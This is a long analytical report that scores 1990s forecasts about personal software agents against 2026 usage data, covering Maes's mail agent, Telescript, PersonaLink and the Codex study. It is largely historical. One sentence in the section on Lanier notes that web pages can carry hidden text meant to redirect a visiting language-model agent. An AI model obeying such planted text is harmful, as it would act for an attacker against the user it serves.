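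Far more people use chatbots than personal agents. In a national poll by Elon University in mid-May 2026, 65% of American adults said they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). The Pew Research Center found a lower figure, with 49% of American adults using chatbots, up from 33% two years before (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, June 2026).

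Oddly, the poll about the past week gave the higher number. The two organizations asked different questions of different samples, and "large language model" may cover things that people do not think of as chatbots, such as the summaries above search results. A gap of 16 percentage points between two respectable polls is a reason not to read much into any single survey of AI use, especially one about agents, since "agent" is an even vaguer word than "chatbot".

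Neither percentage measures delegation. Somebody might ask a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet and then buy a pair on a shop's website. The chatbot may have searched several sites for its advice, so the person delegated part of the search but still made the purchase themselves. Chatbot polls therefore give an upper range for how many people might easily start using an agent because they already have an account with a company that offers one.

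### The Codex study

The best data on agent use come from OpenAI's records. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses those records, through June 11, 2026, to study Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in April 2025 for writing software and later opened to other kinds of work. The study counted who had used Codex rather than asking people whether they used an agent, because their answers would have depended on what they meant by the word. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type so that no researcher read the messages.

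The researchers divided users into three groups: individuals with free or paid personal accounts, people with accounts through an employer or other organization, and OpenAI's own staff. For each group, they calculated what share of the people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex at least once. They also compared how much text the two products had generated, measured in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes.

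| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Codex already generates most of the tokens in organizations and 16.5% of those from individual users, though fewer than 1% of individual users had tried it. Those few use it very heavily, each generating on average at least 19 times as many tokens through Codex as the average active user does with ChatGPT. Token counts exaggerate how much people have delegated, because some of the text is the agent's own intermediate work, which nobody reads. For forecasts of routine use, the first column is the relevant one because they concern the number of people using agents.

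Use was concentrated within professions as well. In firms where the researchers knew people's jobs, Codex generated 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers used but 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

The number of people using Codex each week increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, emphasizes that the number of individual users who were not developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. Growth that large is possible only from a very small starting number. Even if the share of individual users rose fivefold again in the second half of the year, it would still be below 5% in December.

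People also gave Codex bigger jobs. The researchers took a 0.1% random sample of individual accounts whose owners allowed their data to be used for training, and had a language model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI describes these estimates as directional rather than exact. They also cover all the work users requested, whether or not Codex completed it.

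OpenAI's staff give an indication of how quickly habits can change under ideal conditions, since they have no limits on use, receive training, and know the product's makers. In January 2026 the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex. By early April it generated about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. Johnston and colleagues present this as a picture of what agent use might look like once the obstacles are gone, and acknowledge that OpenAI isn't typical. All six researchers also had a reason to find agents important, since four worked at OpenAI and the other two, from Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, were its paid contractors.

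The main weakness of the Codex data for judging forecasts about personal agents is that Codex is mostly a tool for work. In all three groups, the most common requests concerned software. Household administration was the most frequent kind of request for about 0.7% of individual users, and personal finance for about 1%. Someone who delegates a week of programming may still run their own errands. The study also leaves out delegation inside ChatGPT, which can browse the web and run programs. In the week before June 11, 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT used at least one outside tool, although many of those were probably simple searches. Among individual users, the Codex figure therefore understates the use of agents in general but overstates their use for errands.

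### The outcome for scoring

An errand counts as delegated when the agent chooses the steps and carries them out, even if the owner has to approve the result, because people who employ a human assistant also expect to be asked before the assistant spends their money. Use is routine when at least a quarter of people delegate the task as a normal way of doing it. This threshold comes from the forecasts Hermans reported. If a forecast uses a different share, that share applies instead.

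By these rules, all five common errands are past the demonstration level, but none has reached routine use on the strict reading. Finding products is closest, because so many people now ask chatbots for recommendations. Buying is far from routine use, since a quarter of the adults in the United States and Canada is about 75 million people, nearly seven times the number with Muse accounts. The 1995 purchase forecast is therefore unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 3.1.

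On the loose reading, all five tasks reached routine use years ago, through features that most people no longer notice. The table shows the situation at the end of 2026. Its entries for travel and calendars rely partly on OpenAI's statement that Dots can make travel arrangements and schedule meetings, as reported in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

| Task | Strict reading | What the owner still does | Loose reading |
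|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering mail | Product | Grants access, approves replies | Routine use: spam filters |
| Finding products | Product, nearest to routine use | States the wish, picks from the results | Routine use: search and recommendations |
| Buying | Product | Approves each purchase | Routine use: purchases prompted by recommendations |
| Booking travel | Product | Approves or completes the booking | Routine use: fare comparison and alerts |
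| Managing a calendar | Product | Grants access, confirms the time | Routine use: automatic reminders |

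## Forecasts by researchers and writers in the 1990s

People who built or wrote about agents in the 1990s often described what agents would do and sometimes gave a deadline. Most of these forecasts concern products. On the strict reading, products that could take over mail and web research reached the general public in about 2025, with ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent left the checkout to its user, so the date for purchases is 2026, with Muse. One could argue for dates a year or two earlier, but they would hardly change the larger lag ratios.

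### Maes's mail agent

Pattie Maes made one of the shortest-term forecasts. Scott Berkun, a usability specialist at Microsoft, interviewed her for Wired in 1995. According to Elon University's records, she said of turning her group's mail agent into a product, "I suspect in the next two years", which meant by 1997.

The agent, Maxims, worked with the mail program Eudora. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) explains that it could rank messages by sender and decide which to archive, forward or delete. Once it had watched its owner for long enough, it displayed a recommended action for each message in an extra column. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo outline the technique, memory-based learning:

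1. While the owner reads mail, the agent records the features of each situation and what the owner did.
2. When a new message arrives, the agent looks for the most similar situation in its records.
3. It proposes the action that the owner took then, and calculates how confident it is.
4. Two thresholds determine what happens next. If its confidence passes the "tell-me" threshold, the agent shows the suggestion. If it passes the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acts without asking.

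If an owner had deleted every previous notice about parking, the agent would soon show "delete" beside the next one, and the owner could later let it delete them without asking. Maes (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, added that owners could also teach such an agent by correcting its mistakes and training it on hypothetical examples. As Nwana explains, the approach suits only work that is repetitive and that different people do differently. Without repetition, the agent has nothing to learn, and if everybody did the work the same way, a programmer could write one set of rules for them all.

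The company that Maes co-founded to sell agents instead built Firefly, which recommended music and films and grew out of HOMR, a system from her laboratory. People rated music in a survey, and the program recommended what other users with similar tastes liked. Firefly also put people with similar tastes in touch with one another, and Hidden Heroes' *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes almost invented social media* describes it as a beginning of social networks. Microsoft bought the company in 1998.

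In 1996, it was unclear whether a learning mail agent would have been worth buying. Nwana describes a similar calendar agent at Carnegie Mellon University that had learned several thousand rules over five user-years. Its makers conceded that they had not yet shown that it significantly reduced anyone's workload.

On the loose reading, a junk-mail filter that learns from its owner's corrections counts as the product Maes predicted. Apple included one in its Mail program in 2002, which gives a lag ratio of (2002 − 1995) ÷ 2, or 3.5. On the strict reading, the ratio is about 15. The filter's form score is 0.83, because it handles only junk and so gets half marks for the task. The agents of 2026 score 0.67. They can do everything with mail that Maxims did, but they rely mainly on general training and written instructions, and they converse with the user instead of filling in a column.

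Maes was much more doubtful about agents with common-sense knowledge that understand why people do things. Elon University quotes her as calling this a goal "that I believe we may never achieve". Agents could not take charge of a mailbox until language models had learned a great deal about the world from text. The modest learning agent that she expected within two years continued as a feature of ordinary mail programs.

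Maes made a larger forecast, without a date, in a 1995 article for Scientific American. She expected agents to search, remember and shop for their owners, giving almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had. People would speak or gesture to them, and they would appear on the screen as "living" entities with facial expressions. She also hoped to breed better agents by combining the most successful ones. The task and the business arrangement get full marks, since Muse is free. The method gets half marks because today's agents learn but nobody breeds them this way. The interface also gets half marks because people can talk to agents but seldom see a face. The form score is 0.75.

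### Who would browse the net

In a 1995 column for Wired, Negroponte predicted that browsing the net would be a passing phase. He wrote that people did it only because they had the time, and that in the future nearly as few people would browse it as used libraries at the time. "Agents will be doing that for most of us," he added. Elon University keeps a copy of the passage.

He gave no year, so the claim has no lag ratio. For three decades the opposite happened, as the number of people browsing grew enormously, and few people have a personal agent even now. Chatbots make the forecast look better than it did in 2020, because someone can ask one to summarize five websites instead of browsing them. Most chatbot users still browse as well.

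Negroponte's other descriptions can be scored for form. In *Being Digital* he rejected the idea of one all-knowing agent. He thought a "much more likely outcome", as quoted by Elon University, was a collection of programs and appliances that are each good at one thing and very good at communicating with the others. OpenAI's Dots is a general agent that works through specialized apps, so his prediction about method gets half marks. He was also half right about the butler, since agents now converse and ask before acting but rarely answer the telephone. His anonymous shopping agents have not arrived, since Muse often shops through its owner's account and shops still need a name for delivery. He gets full marks for the task of browsing, which makes the form score 0.5.

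Etzioni and Weld made explicit forecasts in May 1995, one of them with a deadline. They thought keyword searches were poor at finding a reliable florist in Chicago or the White House's fax number. They predicted that within two years "Automated Information Brokers" would choose between the existing search indexes by cost, coverage and speed, then prune the results. For example, a user could ask for product catalogs from one particular company.

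This forecast came true on time. The researchers' own university was already developing such a broker, and within months it opened MetaCrawler, a public service that sent each query to several search engines and merged the answers. MetaCrawler did not take the engines' costs into account, so the forecast gets half marks for method and a form score of 0.75. The strict and loose readings give the same result because the forecast describes a search tool, not full delegation. Maes was also forecasting a product that her own laboratory had already built, but hers was harder to trust because a mail agent can delete a message that its owner needs, while a bad list of links only wastes a minute.

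Etzioni and Weld also predicted that people would not appreciate cute personalities in operating systems or business software, and that Microsoft's Bob, a cartoon interface for home computers, would disappear. Microsoft dropped Bob the following year. It then added an animated paperclip to Office, which it also eventually abandoned.

Their broadest forecast was that the internet and the web "will eventually disappear" from view, as machine instructions had disappeared beneath programming languages. They expected busy executives, inexperienced users and people with handheld computers to refuse to deal with the net directly, and to delegate to agents that handled simple tasks without supervision and gave concise answers to complex questions. The phone did become the usual way to reach an agent, but for a long time before that it gave people more websites and apps to operate themselves. The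 forecast gets full marks for the task and the interface but half for the method, because owners still supervise purchases and messages, so its form score is 0.83.

### Forecasts with longer deadlines

In a 1996 survey, Nwana made forecasts for three time horizons. The short-term forecast was that basic agents would filter mail and schedule meetings, and that many companies would call products agents when they were not. Some products were already being mislabelled this way, and Nwana had come across "compression agents" that were simply disk compressors.

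Nwana expected the medium term, three to five years, to bring assistants, web guides, memory aids and entertainment filters. Agents would also pay for services and do "some restricted buying and selling on our behalf". Nwana's model for this was Kasbah, a marketplace at MIT. In Maes's example, the owner of a U2 album tells an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months, and hold out for a high price until near the end. The agent then negotiates with other people's agents.

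The medium-term forecast was due in 2001. By then, shoppers on eBay could set a maximum price and let the site raise their bids in small steps. This very restricted kind of buying is enough for the loose reading. The strict reading also requires the agent to find the product, which happened in 2026, so the ratio is 6. The form score is 0.5 on both readings. Muse does the whole task, but it visits ordinary shops and does not haggle with other agents. eBay's bidding tool did a small part of the task in a marketplace somewhat like Kasbah. However, Nwana had thought that such agents might make middlemen redundant, and eBay is a middleman.

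Nwana expected that in the long term, "more than seven years", agents would be autonomous, learn, and cooperate with one another. This forecast set no latest date, so it could not be checked against a deadline. It was still a useful correction to the press coverage of the time. Nwana wrote that agents were only about to leave the laboratories, and feared that overselling them would drive away interest and then funding. But the same survey warned that any information-based organization that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", though those that waited 25 years seem to have suffered little harm.

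The Canadian writer Stephen Downes expected agents somewhat later. In *User Agents*, Downes (1998) imagined a computer greeting its owner with the morning's news, a choice of stocks, a new restaurant, three meetings and an accepted application for a course, with a link to pay the $245 fee. He wrote that this was "coming to your desktop early in the next century". The page also has a date in 1999, but Downes calls 1996 "14 dog years ago", or two years, which places the writing in 1998.

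If "early" means by 2010, Downes allowed 12 years. Email alerts and personalized home pages were common well before then, so the forecast was on time on the loose reading. On the strict reading, the ratio is about 2.3. In the method Downes described, each person would have a profile that different websites could read with permission, like the Passport that Firefly had developed with partners including Barnes and Noble. Agents now mostly work through their owners' accounts or operate websites as a person would, so the method gets no marks. The forecast did well on the task and the daily briefing, so its form score is 0.67, or 0.5 if alerts count.

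In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 most routine business transactions, such as purchases, travel bookings and reservations, would take place between a person and a "virtual personality", often with an animated human face. In his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he had predicted that intelligent assistants would appear in the mid-1990s, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s article on the book.

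In 2009 people bought a great deal online, but they did so by filling in forms, which have no personality. Automated telephone lines with speech recognition came closer to the forecast. Many large companies used them for the first stage of a call, but not for most of their sales. The forecast therefore remains unmet on both readings, with a lag ratio of at least (2026 − 1999) ÷ 10, or 2.7. Its form score is 0.75, because agents now handle such transactions but usually without a face. Telephone lines would score 0.5.

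Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, argued that his book made predictions for decades, not years, and counted some near misses as "essentially correct". He gave the example of translating telephones, which were not on sale in June 2009 but were popular by December. The argument is reasonable for a six-month delay, but it does not make the prediction about virtual personalities correct, because even if "2009" covered every year until his next date, 2019, the ratio would still be at least 1.4.

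### Bell and Lanier

The clearest skeptical forecast is Gordon Bell's remark, in the Elon University database, that useful agents would disappoint by 2000. He was right under a strict definition of "agent". In 2000, Maes's mail agent was not on sale, Microsoft owned her company, and nobody could buy an agent that booked a trip. But Etzioni and Weld had counted search engines as agents, and under that looser definition Bell was wrong, because millions of people relied on search engines.

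Bell's success is weaker evidence of insight into agents than it might seem, because in the same answer he dismissed object-oriented programming. He thought it would not significantly change how people built software, yet it became a standard way to build it. His forecast about agents ran only to 2000, and he never said that useful agents were impossible, so the products of 2026 don't count against it.

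Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, opposed agents on principle, and in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* he called the idea "both wrong and evil". He thought an agent differed from an ordinary filter only in the mind of its user. In his view, users defer to the program because it is supposed to be smart, begin to think of it as a person, and then limit themselves to the categories it can represent. He pointed to owners of Apple's Newton handheld computer, who he thought contorted themselves to make it look clever. He had no objection to a program whose actions users could inspect and edit, but he did not consider such a program an agent.

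Lanier predicted that advertising would turn into "the art of controlling agents", by bribery or hacking. He also expected agents to narrow what people saw, because each would work from an oversimplified model of its owner's interests. Somebody curious about Balinese ritual, for example, would be classed as interested in travel and offered a travel game show. Lanier added in *My Problem with Agents* that "counter-agent agencies" would learn how agents worked in order to attract them, while ordinary people without that knowledge would become invisible. He worried most about agents that shopped for medicine or a child's education.

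These predictions have no dates, but on the loose reading they describe the following decades well. Companies pay specialists to push their pages up search results, and recommendation systems often reduce a person to a few crude interests. The evidence about agents that act is newer. A web page can carry hidden text meant to redirect a visiting language-model agent, which is the kind of hacking Lanier had in mind. The form score, which covers the method and the business arrangement, is 0.75 on the loose reading and 0.5 on the strict one.

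His central claim has held up less well. The Softbot already planned steps that its user had not specified, regardless of what the user believed about it, and current agents do so for much longer tasks. Muse still chooses its own steps even though its owner can change its permissions or take over, so being editable doesn't stop a program from being an agent. It is reasonable to ask whether people diminish themselves to suit such programs, but that can't be determined from a list of products.

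### Shneiderman against Maes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, debated Maes at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is an edited record of the debates.

Shneiderman wanted people to see what was available, predict what the computer would do, and take responsibility for the result. He showed FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as colored dots arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider for length or choosing a type of film changed the display within a tenth of a second. Another display plotted about 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. Unexpected lines in it looked at first like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests made in one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anybody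 could program an agent to look for a pattern that nobody had anticipated. He thought screens should show 4,000 or more items at once.

Maes replied that Shneiderman had chosen well-organized data and professional users. She said the web was unstructured and always changing, so nobody could map it, and most of its new users could not program a video recorder. She also argued that people with too much work delegate some of it, however good their tools are, and said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. She had chosen tasks in which mistakes would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. She insisted that agents complement direct manipulation, and suggested adding one to FilmFinder to highlight films the user might like.

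Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the title suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive programs below the surface as long as the controls stayed predictable. He noted that Firefly's description of its own system did not use the word "agent", and that people used the site by clicking. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible. When he quoted her forecast of agents as "living entities", she said it came from separate research on animated characters. But the forecast closely matches her Scientific American article about software agents, so she had evidently changed her mind in under two years.

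By 2000, and for at least two decades afterward, Shneiderman's forecast of what people would see and do had held up better. People clicked, and later tapped, their way through websites and apps. The adaptive programs that Maes wanted ranked search results and recommended films, but they worked out of sight, as both had agreed. The displays Shneiderman favored, which showed thousands of items as dots, fared poorly outside specialist work, and most people see only a few items at a time on a phone.

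His judgment of natural language has not held up. In 1997 he said that it had not been a success, citing database and spreadsheet programs that had vanished from the market, and that the social interface was "not to be the future of computing". Both remarks were reasonable then and remained so for 25 years, but by 2026 about half of American adults or more were using programs that converse in plain language. His forecast about speech has held up better. He expected it to remain in niches such as hands-busy work because speaking uses the same short-term memory as solving a problem. People do talk to voice assistants, but the agents of 2026 still depend heavily on text.

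Maes was right about delegation in the long run, but she expected interfaces to change too quickly. She said that the browser would be the "one and only interface" within a year, and 29 years later it still is not. Maes and Shneiderman were each partly right about control. Today's agents work out the steps themselves, as Maes wanted, but they need the owner's approval, which leaves the owner with the responsibility that Shneiderman considered central.

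In the published debate, Shneiderman added a story about his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague photographed the event with it, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed the colleague, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer.

### The scores

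Where the strict and loose scores for form differ, the table gives both, as strict / loose. Nwana's short-term forecast is due in 1999, when his medium term begins. On the loose reading, mail-sorting rules had already met it.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Lag ratio, strict | Lag ratio, loose | Form score | Parts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes 1995: learning mail agent on sale | 2 | about 15 | 3.5 | 0.67 / 0.83 | 3 |
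| Etzioni and Weld 1995: information brokers | 2 | 1 or less | 1 or less | 0.75 | 2 |
| Nwana 1996: basic mail and calendar agents | 3 | about 9.7 | 1 or less | 1 / 0.5 | 1 |
| Nwana 1996: restricted buying and selling | 5 | 6 | 1 or less | 0.5 | 2 |
| Downes 1998: personal agents on the desktop | 12 | about 2.3 | 1 or less | 0.67 / 0.5 | 3 |
| Kurzweil 1999: most routine transactions | 10 | at least 2.7 | at least 2.7 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 2 |
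| Maes 1995: digital support staff | no date | none | none | 0.75 | 4 |
| Negroponte 1995: agents browse for most people | no date | none | none | 0.5 | 4 |
| Etzioni and Weld 1995: the web becomes invisible | no date | none | none | 0.83 | 3 |

Four of the five high strict ratios are for events that happened together in 2025 and 2026, once language models could operate websites. The forecasts therefore did not fail independently, and the ratios mainly reflect how short a deadline each forecaster set. Downes has the lowest of these ratios because he allowed 12 years, not because he understood the obstacles better.

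For the skeptics, the verdict depends on the year in which one asks.

| Skeptical claim | Which side was right in 2000 | Which side is right in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell: useful agents will disappoint by 2000 | Skeptic on the strict reading, believers on the loose | Expired |
| Lanier: agents exist only in the user's mind | Skeptic for most products, but not for the Softbot | Believers |
| Lanier: advertisers will learn to control agents | Too early to tell | Skeptic on the loose reading, open on the strict |
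| Shneiderman: people will prefer direct control | Skeptic | Skeptic for most everyday use, though agents are gaining |
| Shneiderman: conversation is not the future of computing | Skeptic | Believers |
| Shneiderman: speech will stay in niches | Skeptic | Mostly skeptic |

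## Forecasts by companies and market analysts in the 1990s

Companies and market analysts also predicted when agents would arrive, and some set deadlines of less than a year. Both groups had money at stake. Analysts sold their figures to firms deciding what to build. AT&T, the American telephone company, opened a network designed for agents, and Microsoft put animated helpers into its software.

### Ovum's market projection

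In 1994 the British market research company Ovum published a report called *Intelligent Agents: The New Revolution in Software*. Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Applying Agent Technology*, a paper from 1995, cite its projection that annual revenue from agent software would grow from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion by 2000. That is a 70-fold increase in six years, and the implied growth per year is

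**(2,600 ÷ 37)^(1/6) ≈ 2.03**

so the market would have had to double every year, six times in a row.

The text of Jennings and Wooldridge's paper describes Ovum's forecast as worldwide, but the chart covers only the United States and Europe. The chart also gives a total of $239 million for a year in between, which it labels 1995 in one place and 1996 in another. If the year was 1995, Ovum expected revenue to grow more than sixfold in twelve months and then by about 60% a year. If it was 1996, the expected growth was steadier. Only Ovum's original report could settle these points.

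Much of the market projected in the chart, such as network management and the automation of business processes, had little to do with personal agents. Messaging and information retrieval together account for more than half of the total for 2000, and handheld assistants for less than 5%.

Nobody appears to have published a revenue figure for 2000 that uses Ovum's categories. It would have been hard to produce one because the nearest things to personal agents were by then mostly features of other products. Mail filters came with mail programs, and search engines earned their money from advertisers. The total might have been near $2.6 billion with search advertising included, but it would have been very small if it covered only software that took over a personal errand. This report therefore doesn't give the projection a lag ratio.

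The accounts of General Magic, which developed the Telescript language for mobile agents, suggest that the market started badly. General Magic (1996) reported revenue of $4.7 million for the first nine months of 1996, down from $9.3 million a year earlier. Even the higher figure is less than 4% of Ovum's $239 million. General Magic also reported that most of its licensing revenue in the third quarter of 1995 was a fee for Telescript, so the money came from a company planning a service, not from people using agents. In 1999 two BT researchers, Nwana and Ndumu, looked back on the field's first five years in the press in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* and wrote that Ovum had "wildly speculated".

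### Janca's experts and Hermans's chronology

Peter Janca's May 1995 study, *Pragmatic Application of Information Agents*, came from the market research firm BIS Strategic Decisions. It was a Delphi study, meaning that Janca questioned a panel of experts. Hermans combined its results with other expectations in a chronology, and admitted in a footnote that the entries were "rather good guesses than hard facts". In the footnotes, Hermans credits Janca with the predictions about users, but not with those about search and internet traffic, which date from 1996, when Hermans was writing.

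The panel expected users to recognize the word "agent" by the end of 1996. By 1997, it expected a quarter of them to find agents personally helpful and say they had used one. Wizards counted as agents, and Jennings and Wooldridge had already described the Tip Wizard in Microsoft Excel as one. On this loose reading, the 1997 forecast was probably right, although few people would have used the word "agent". The strict reading requires a quarter of users to have delegated something, which has still not happened, so the lag ratio is at least (2026 − 1995) ÷ 2, or 15.5.

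The panel predicted that by 2000 a quarter of users would trust an agent to search the internet for products they might buy. If using a search engine counts, this came true at about the right time. On a stricter reading, people must leave the search to the program, which is not yet routine, although chatbots have brought it closer. The ratio for the stricter reading is at least 6.2, the same as for the panel's more tentative forecast that these users might also let the agent make the purchase.

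The panel also expected about 10% of users to regard five problems as solved by 1999 or 2000: ease of use, security, privacy, training and support, and "continuity". Continuity meant knowing that an agent had completed its journey through the network and being able to rely on its report. The panel expected users to add the problem of overloaded agents to this list about a year later. The forecast is about users' opinions, and 10% is a low threshold, since many people in 2000 may have thought their mail filter was safe enough. For agents that act, the forecast looks far too early. Muse and Dots still need separate safety checks, and fewer than 10% of adults have an agent to judge. The strict ratio is at least 6.2, and the loose one is unknown.

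Janca's respondents were more cautious about complete security for personal information. Some expected it by 2020 at the latest, and others thought it impossible because new methods of attack would accompany new methods of defence. One called the question misplaced, since encryption should protect data whether or not an agent handles it. Complete security has not arrived, but the ratio is only 1.2 so far because those who expected it allowed up to 25 years.

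In 1996, Hermans predicted that software as effective as a research librarian would be on sale in 1998. Google launched its search engine that year, which satisfies a loose reading of the prediction. But a librarian also asks what the reader really needs, judges the sources and follows up what they contain. Ordinary people could first delegate that kind of research to software in about 2025, which gives a strict ratio of 14.5 (about 29 years instead of the predicted 2).

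Hermans expected that by 2000 agents would understand any request written in ordinary language and ask questions when it was ambiguous. From 1997 the search site Ask Jeeves invited people to type questions in plain English, but it understood few of them. In 2022 ChatGPT did what Hermans had described, which gives the forecast a strict ratio of 6.5. Hermans also expected agents to resolve ambiguities using what they knew of their owner's preferences, but not before 2005. That forecast gives only an earliest date, so it cannot be late.

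Hermans's strangest forecast, that agents would "probably" generate more internet traffic than people by about the turn of the century, has partly come true. Search engine crawlers, price-copying programs and spam programs came to make a very large share of the requests that websites receive, and may well have overtaken people, though long after 2000. People could still generate more traffic by volume of data, because they watch so much video. Most of the programs work for companies, whereas Hermans had users' own agents in mind. The forecast remains unmet for personal agents, with a ratio of at least 7.5.

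Hermans expected so much use partly because he thought websites would charge a few cents a page and people would need agents to decide which pages were worth the price. He predicted that safe ways to make such small payments would "probably" exist within a year. Most websites turned to advertising instead and kept their pages free to read, which removed one of the expected uses for agents.

### How a Telescript agent travelled and traded

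General Magic began as a project at Apple. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*, three veterans of the Macintosh team, Bill Atkinson, Andy Hertzfeld and Marc Porat, wanted to build a handheld communicator but found too little support. They formed their own company in 1990, and Apple kept a 10% stake. Sony, Motorola, AT&T, Matsushita and Philips joined as partners. In January 1994, the company announced Telescript, its agent language. In General Magic's *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), Porat said that people had too much to do and that Telescript would let them "offload work to helpful electronic assistants called agents".

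*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains the design of Telescript, which White had helped to lead. Normally, one computer gets another to do something by sending a request and waiting for a reply. Deleting 50 old files from a server this way takes one request and reply to get the list and another for each file, or 102 messages in total. With Telescript, the user's computer sent the server a program that selected and deleted the files there. The network carried only the message containing the program, however many files there were.

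This was a real saving on the slow and expensive connections of the time. It also let people disconnect while their agents worked. White's main example is an evening at the theatre:

1. An application on the owner's communicator creates an agent and gives it the instructions.
2. The agent executes an instruction called *go*, with a "ticket" that specifies the destination. The communicator packs up the running program and its data and sends them to the ticket seller's computer, where the program continues from its next instruction.
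3. The seller's computer hosts a "place", with a resident agent that represents the business. The visiting agent executes *meet*, after which the two programs can use each other's procedures.
4. The visiting agent buys seats for any available evening.
5. It goes on to a florist's place and orders a dozen roses for the date on the tickets.
6. It returns to the communicator and reports what it has bought.

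An agent could not hide whom it represented. In White's other examples, the seller's agent checks that identity against the name on the credit card. Each agent also carried a permit that limited its lifetime, size and computing time, and the system destroyed any agent that exceeded these limits. White included the code for a shopping agent that waits in a warehouse for a price to fall. It spends at most 90% of its allowance there and keeps the rest for the return trip.

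In another example, an agent books a flight to Boston and leaves a second agent at the airline to check for delays on the day of the return flight. The airline could charge a fee for hosting the second agent. A third agent orders a romantic comedy and a pepperoni pizza every Friday, and keeps a list of past films so that it never repeats one.

All of this depended on shops and airlines running Telescript on their computers. White acknowledged in 1996 that the "electronic marketplace" in his examples did not exist yet, although he saw its beginnings in the internet.

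### PersonaLink, 1994 to 1996

On the day General Magic announced Telescript, AT&T (1994) promised to open PersonaLink, the first network based on it, that summer. AT&T said agents on the network would "find, buy and sell things" for their owners and carry out complex transactions. Eventually, it said, an agent might remind a customer of his mother's birthday and offer to send her favourite flowers.

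PersonaLink opened on September 28, 1994. In its launch announcement, AT&T said an electronic shopping mall called Market Square would follow in late 1994, with assistants to help subscribers choose and buy, and that the service would reach desktop computers in 1995. It also said agents would book travel and watch share prices at an unspecified later date.

The agents available at the launch did much less. Pen-Based Computing's *AT&T PersonaLink Delivers Some Magic* (1994) describes rules for forwarding or discarding messages, which some other mail systems also had. A subscriber could send an agent to look up another subscriber's address. A program could also arrive by mail as an agent and install itself with the user's permission. The journal received the handwriting software Graffiti this way without trouble.

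AT&T's guide for subscribers promised access to Market Square, "a revolutionary electronic shopping experience". But in a 1995 BusinessWeek article in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Amy Cortese reported that AT&T expected agents to do people's shopping only "eventually", after they had learned simpler chores such as routing mail.

Price was another obstacle. PersonaLink cost $9.95 a month at first, but subscribers also needed a communicator. IEEE Spectrum gives the initial price of Motorola's Envoy as $1,500, with wireless data fees that could exceed $400 a month. Pen-Based Computing (1993) had warned more than a year before the launch that such costs would have to drop dramatically for the market to succeed.

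By April 1996, PersonaLink had attracted little business and was still the only commercial online service using Telescript, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). That July, AT&T (1996) announced that it would close the service on August 30, after 23 months, as part of its move from private networks to the internet. The announcement describes the agents' work as "customized messaging tasks" and does not mention shopping.

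AT&T offered its subscribers an internet mail program and a web browser from General Magic (1996). People who had signed up to use shopping agents would now visit the shops' websites themselves.

General Magic tried to bring its agents to the web too. In a May 1995 article in Elon University's database, the columnist Stewart Alsop found it unclear how the company could apply Telescript there. General Magic had licensed the language to France Telecom and to a Japanese venture of AT&T, Sony and the telephone company NTT, but it still had to increase the number of subscribers each server could handle. In June 1996, it repackaged Telescript for websites as Tabriz and offered customers a free copy. Revenue in the following quarter was $754,000, less than a quarter of what it had been a year earlier. The company later turned to voice services, and its main source of revenue in 2001 was OnStar,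 General Motors' information service for drivers. Internet News' *General Magic Out of Tricks* (2002) reported its closure that September.

Other companies and laboratories continued to build mobile agents. By 1999 there were hundreds of experimental systems, but Nwana and Ndumu could find no clear application that depended on them, and called them "a solution with no clear problem". Danny Lange of General Magic had given seven reasons for using mobile agents, including less network traffic and the ability to work independently of the owner's computer. Working independently was a good reason, but an agent can do so without moving between computers. Muse, for example, stays on its computer in the cloud and works while its owner is offline.

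White's marketplace gets full marks for the task, because agents now monitor prices and buy things, but none for the method. It gets half marks for the interface, because people give agents errands from a pocket device, but by conversation instead of through a separate application for each kind of errand. It also gets half marks for the business arrangement, because agents pay with their owners' cards, but few shops run anything like a Telescript place. Its form score is 0.5.

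AT&T's two forecasts should be judged separately. Counted in months, the opening of the network has a lag ratio of about 1, which is not very impressive because AT&T controlled the date. The promised buying agents reached the public in 2026. Counting a same-year deadline as one year gives them a ratio of 32, which is high as much because the deadline was short as because the delay was long. On the loose reading, the ratio is 1, because in 1995 the consulting firm Andersen released BargainFinder, a web program that compared the prices of music CDs.

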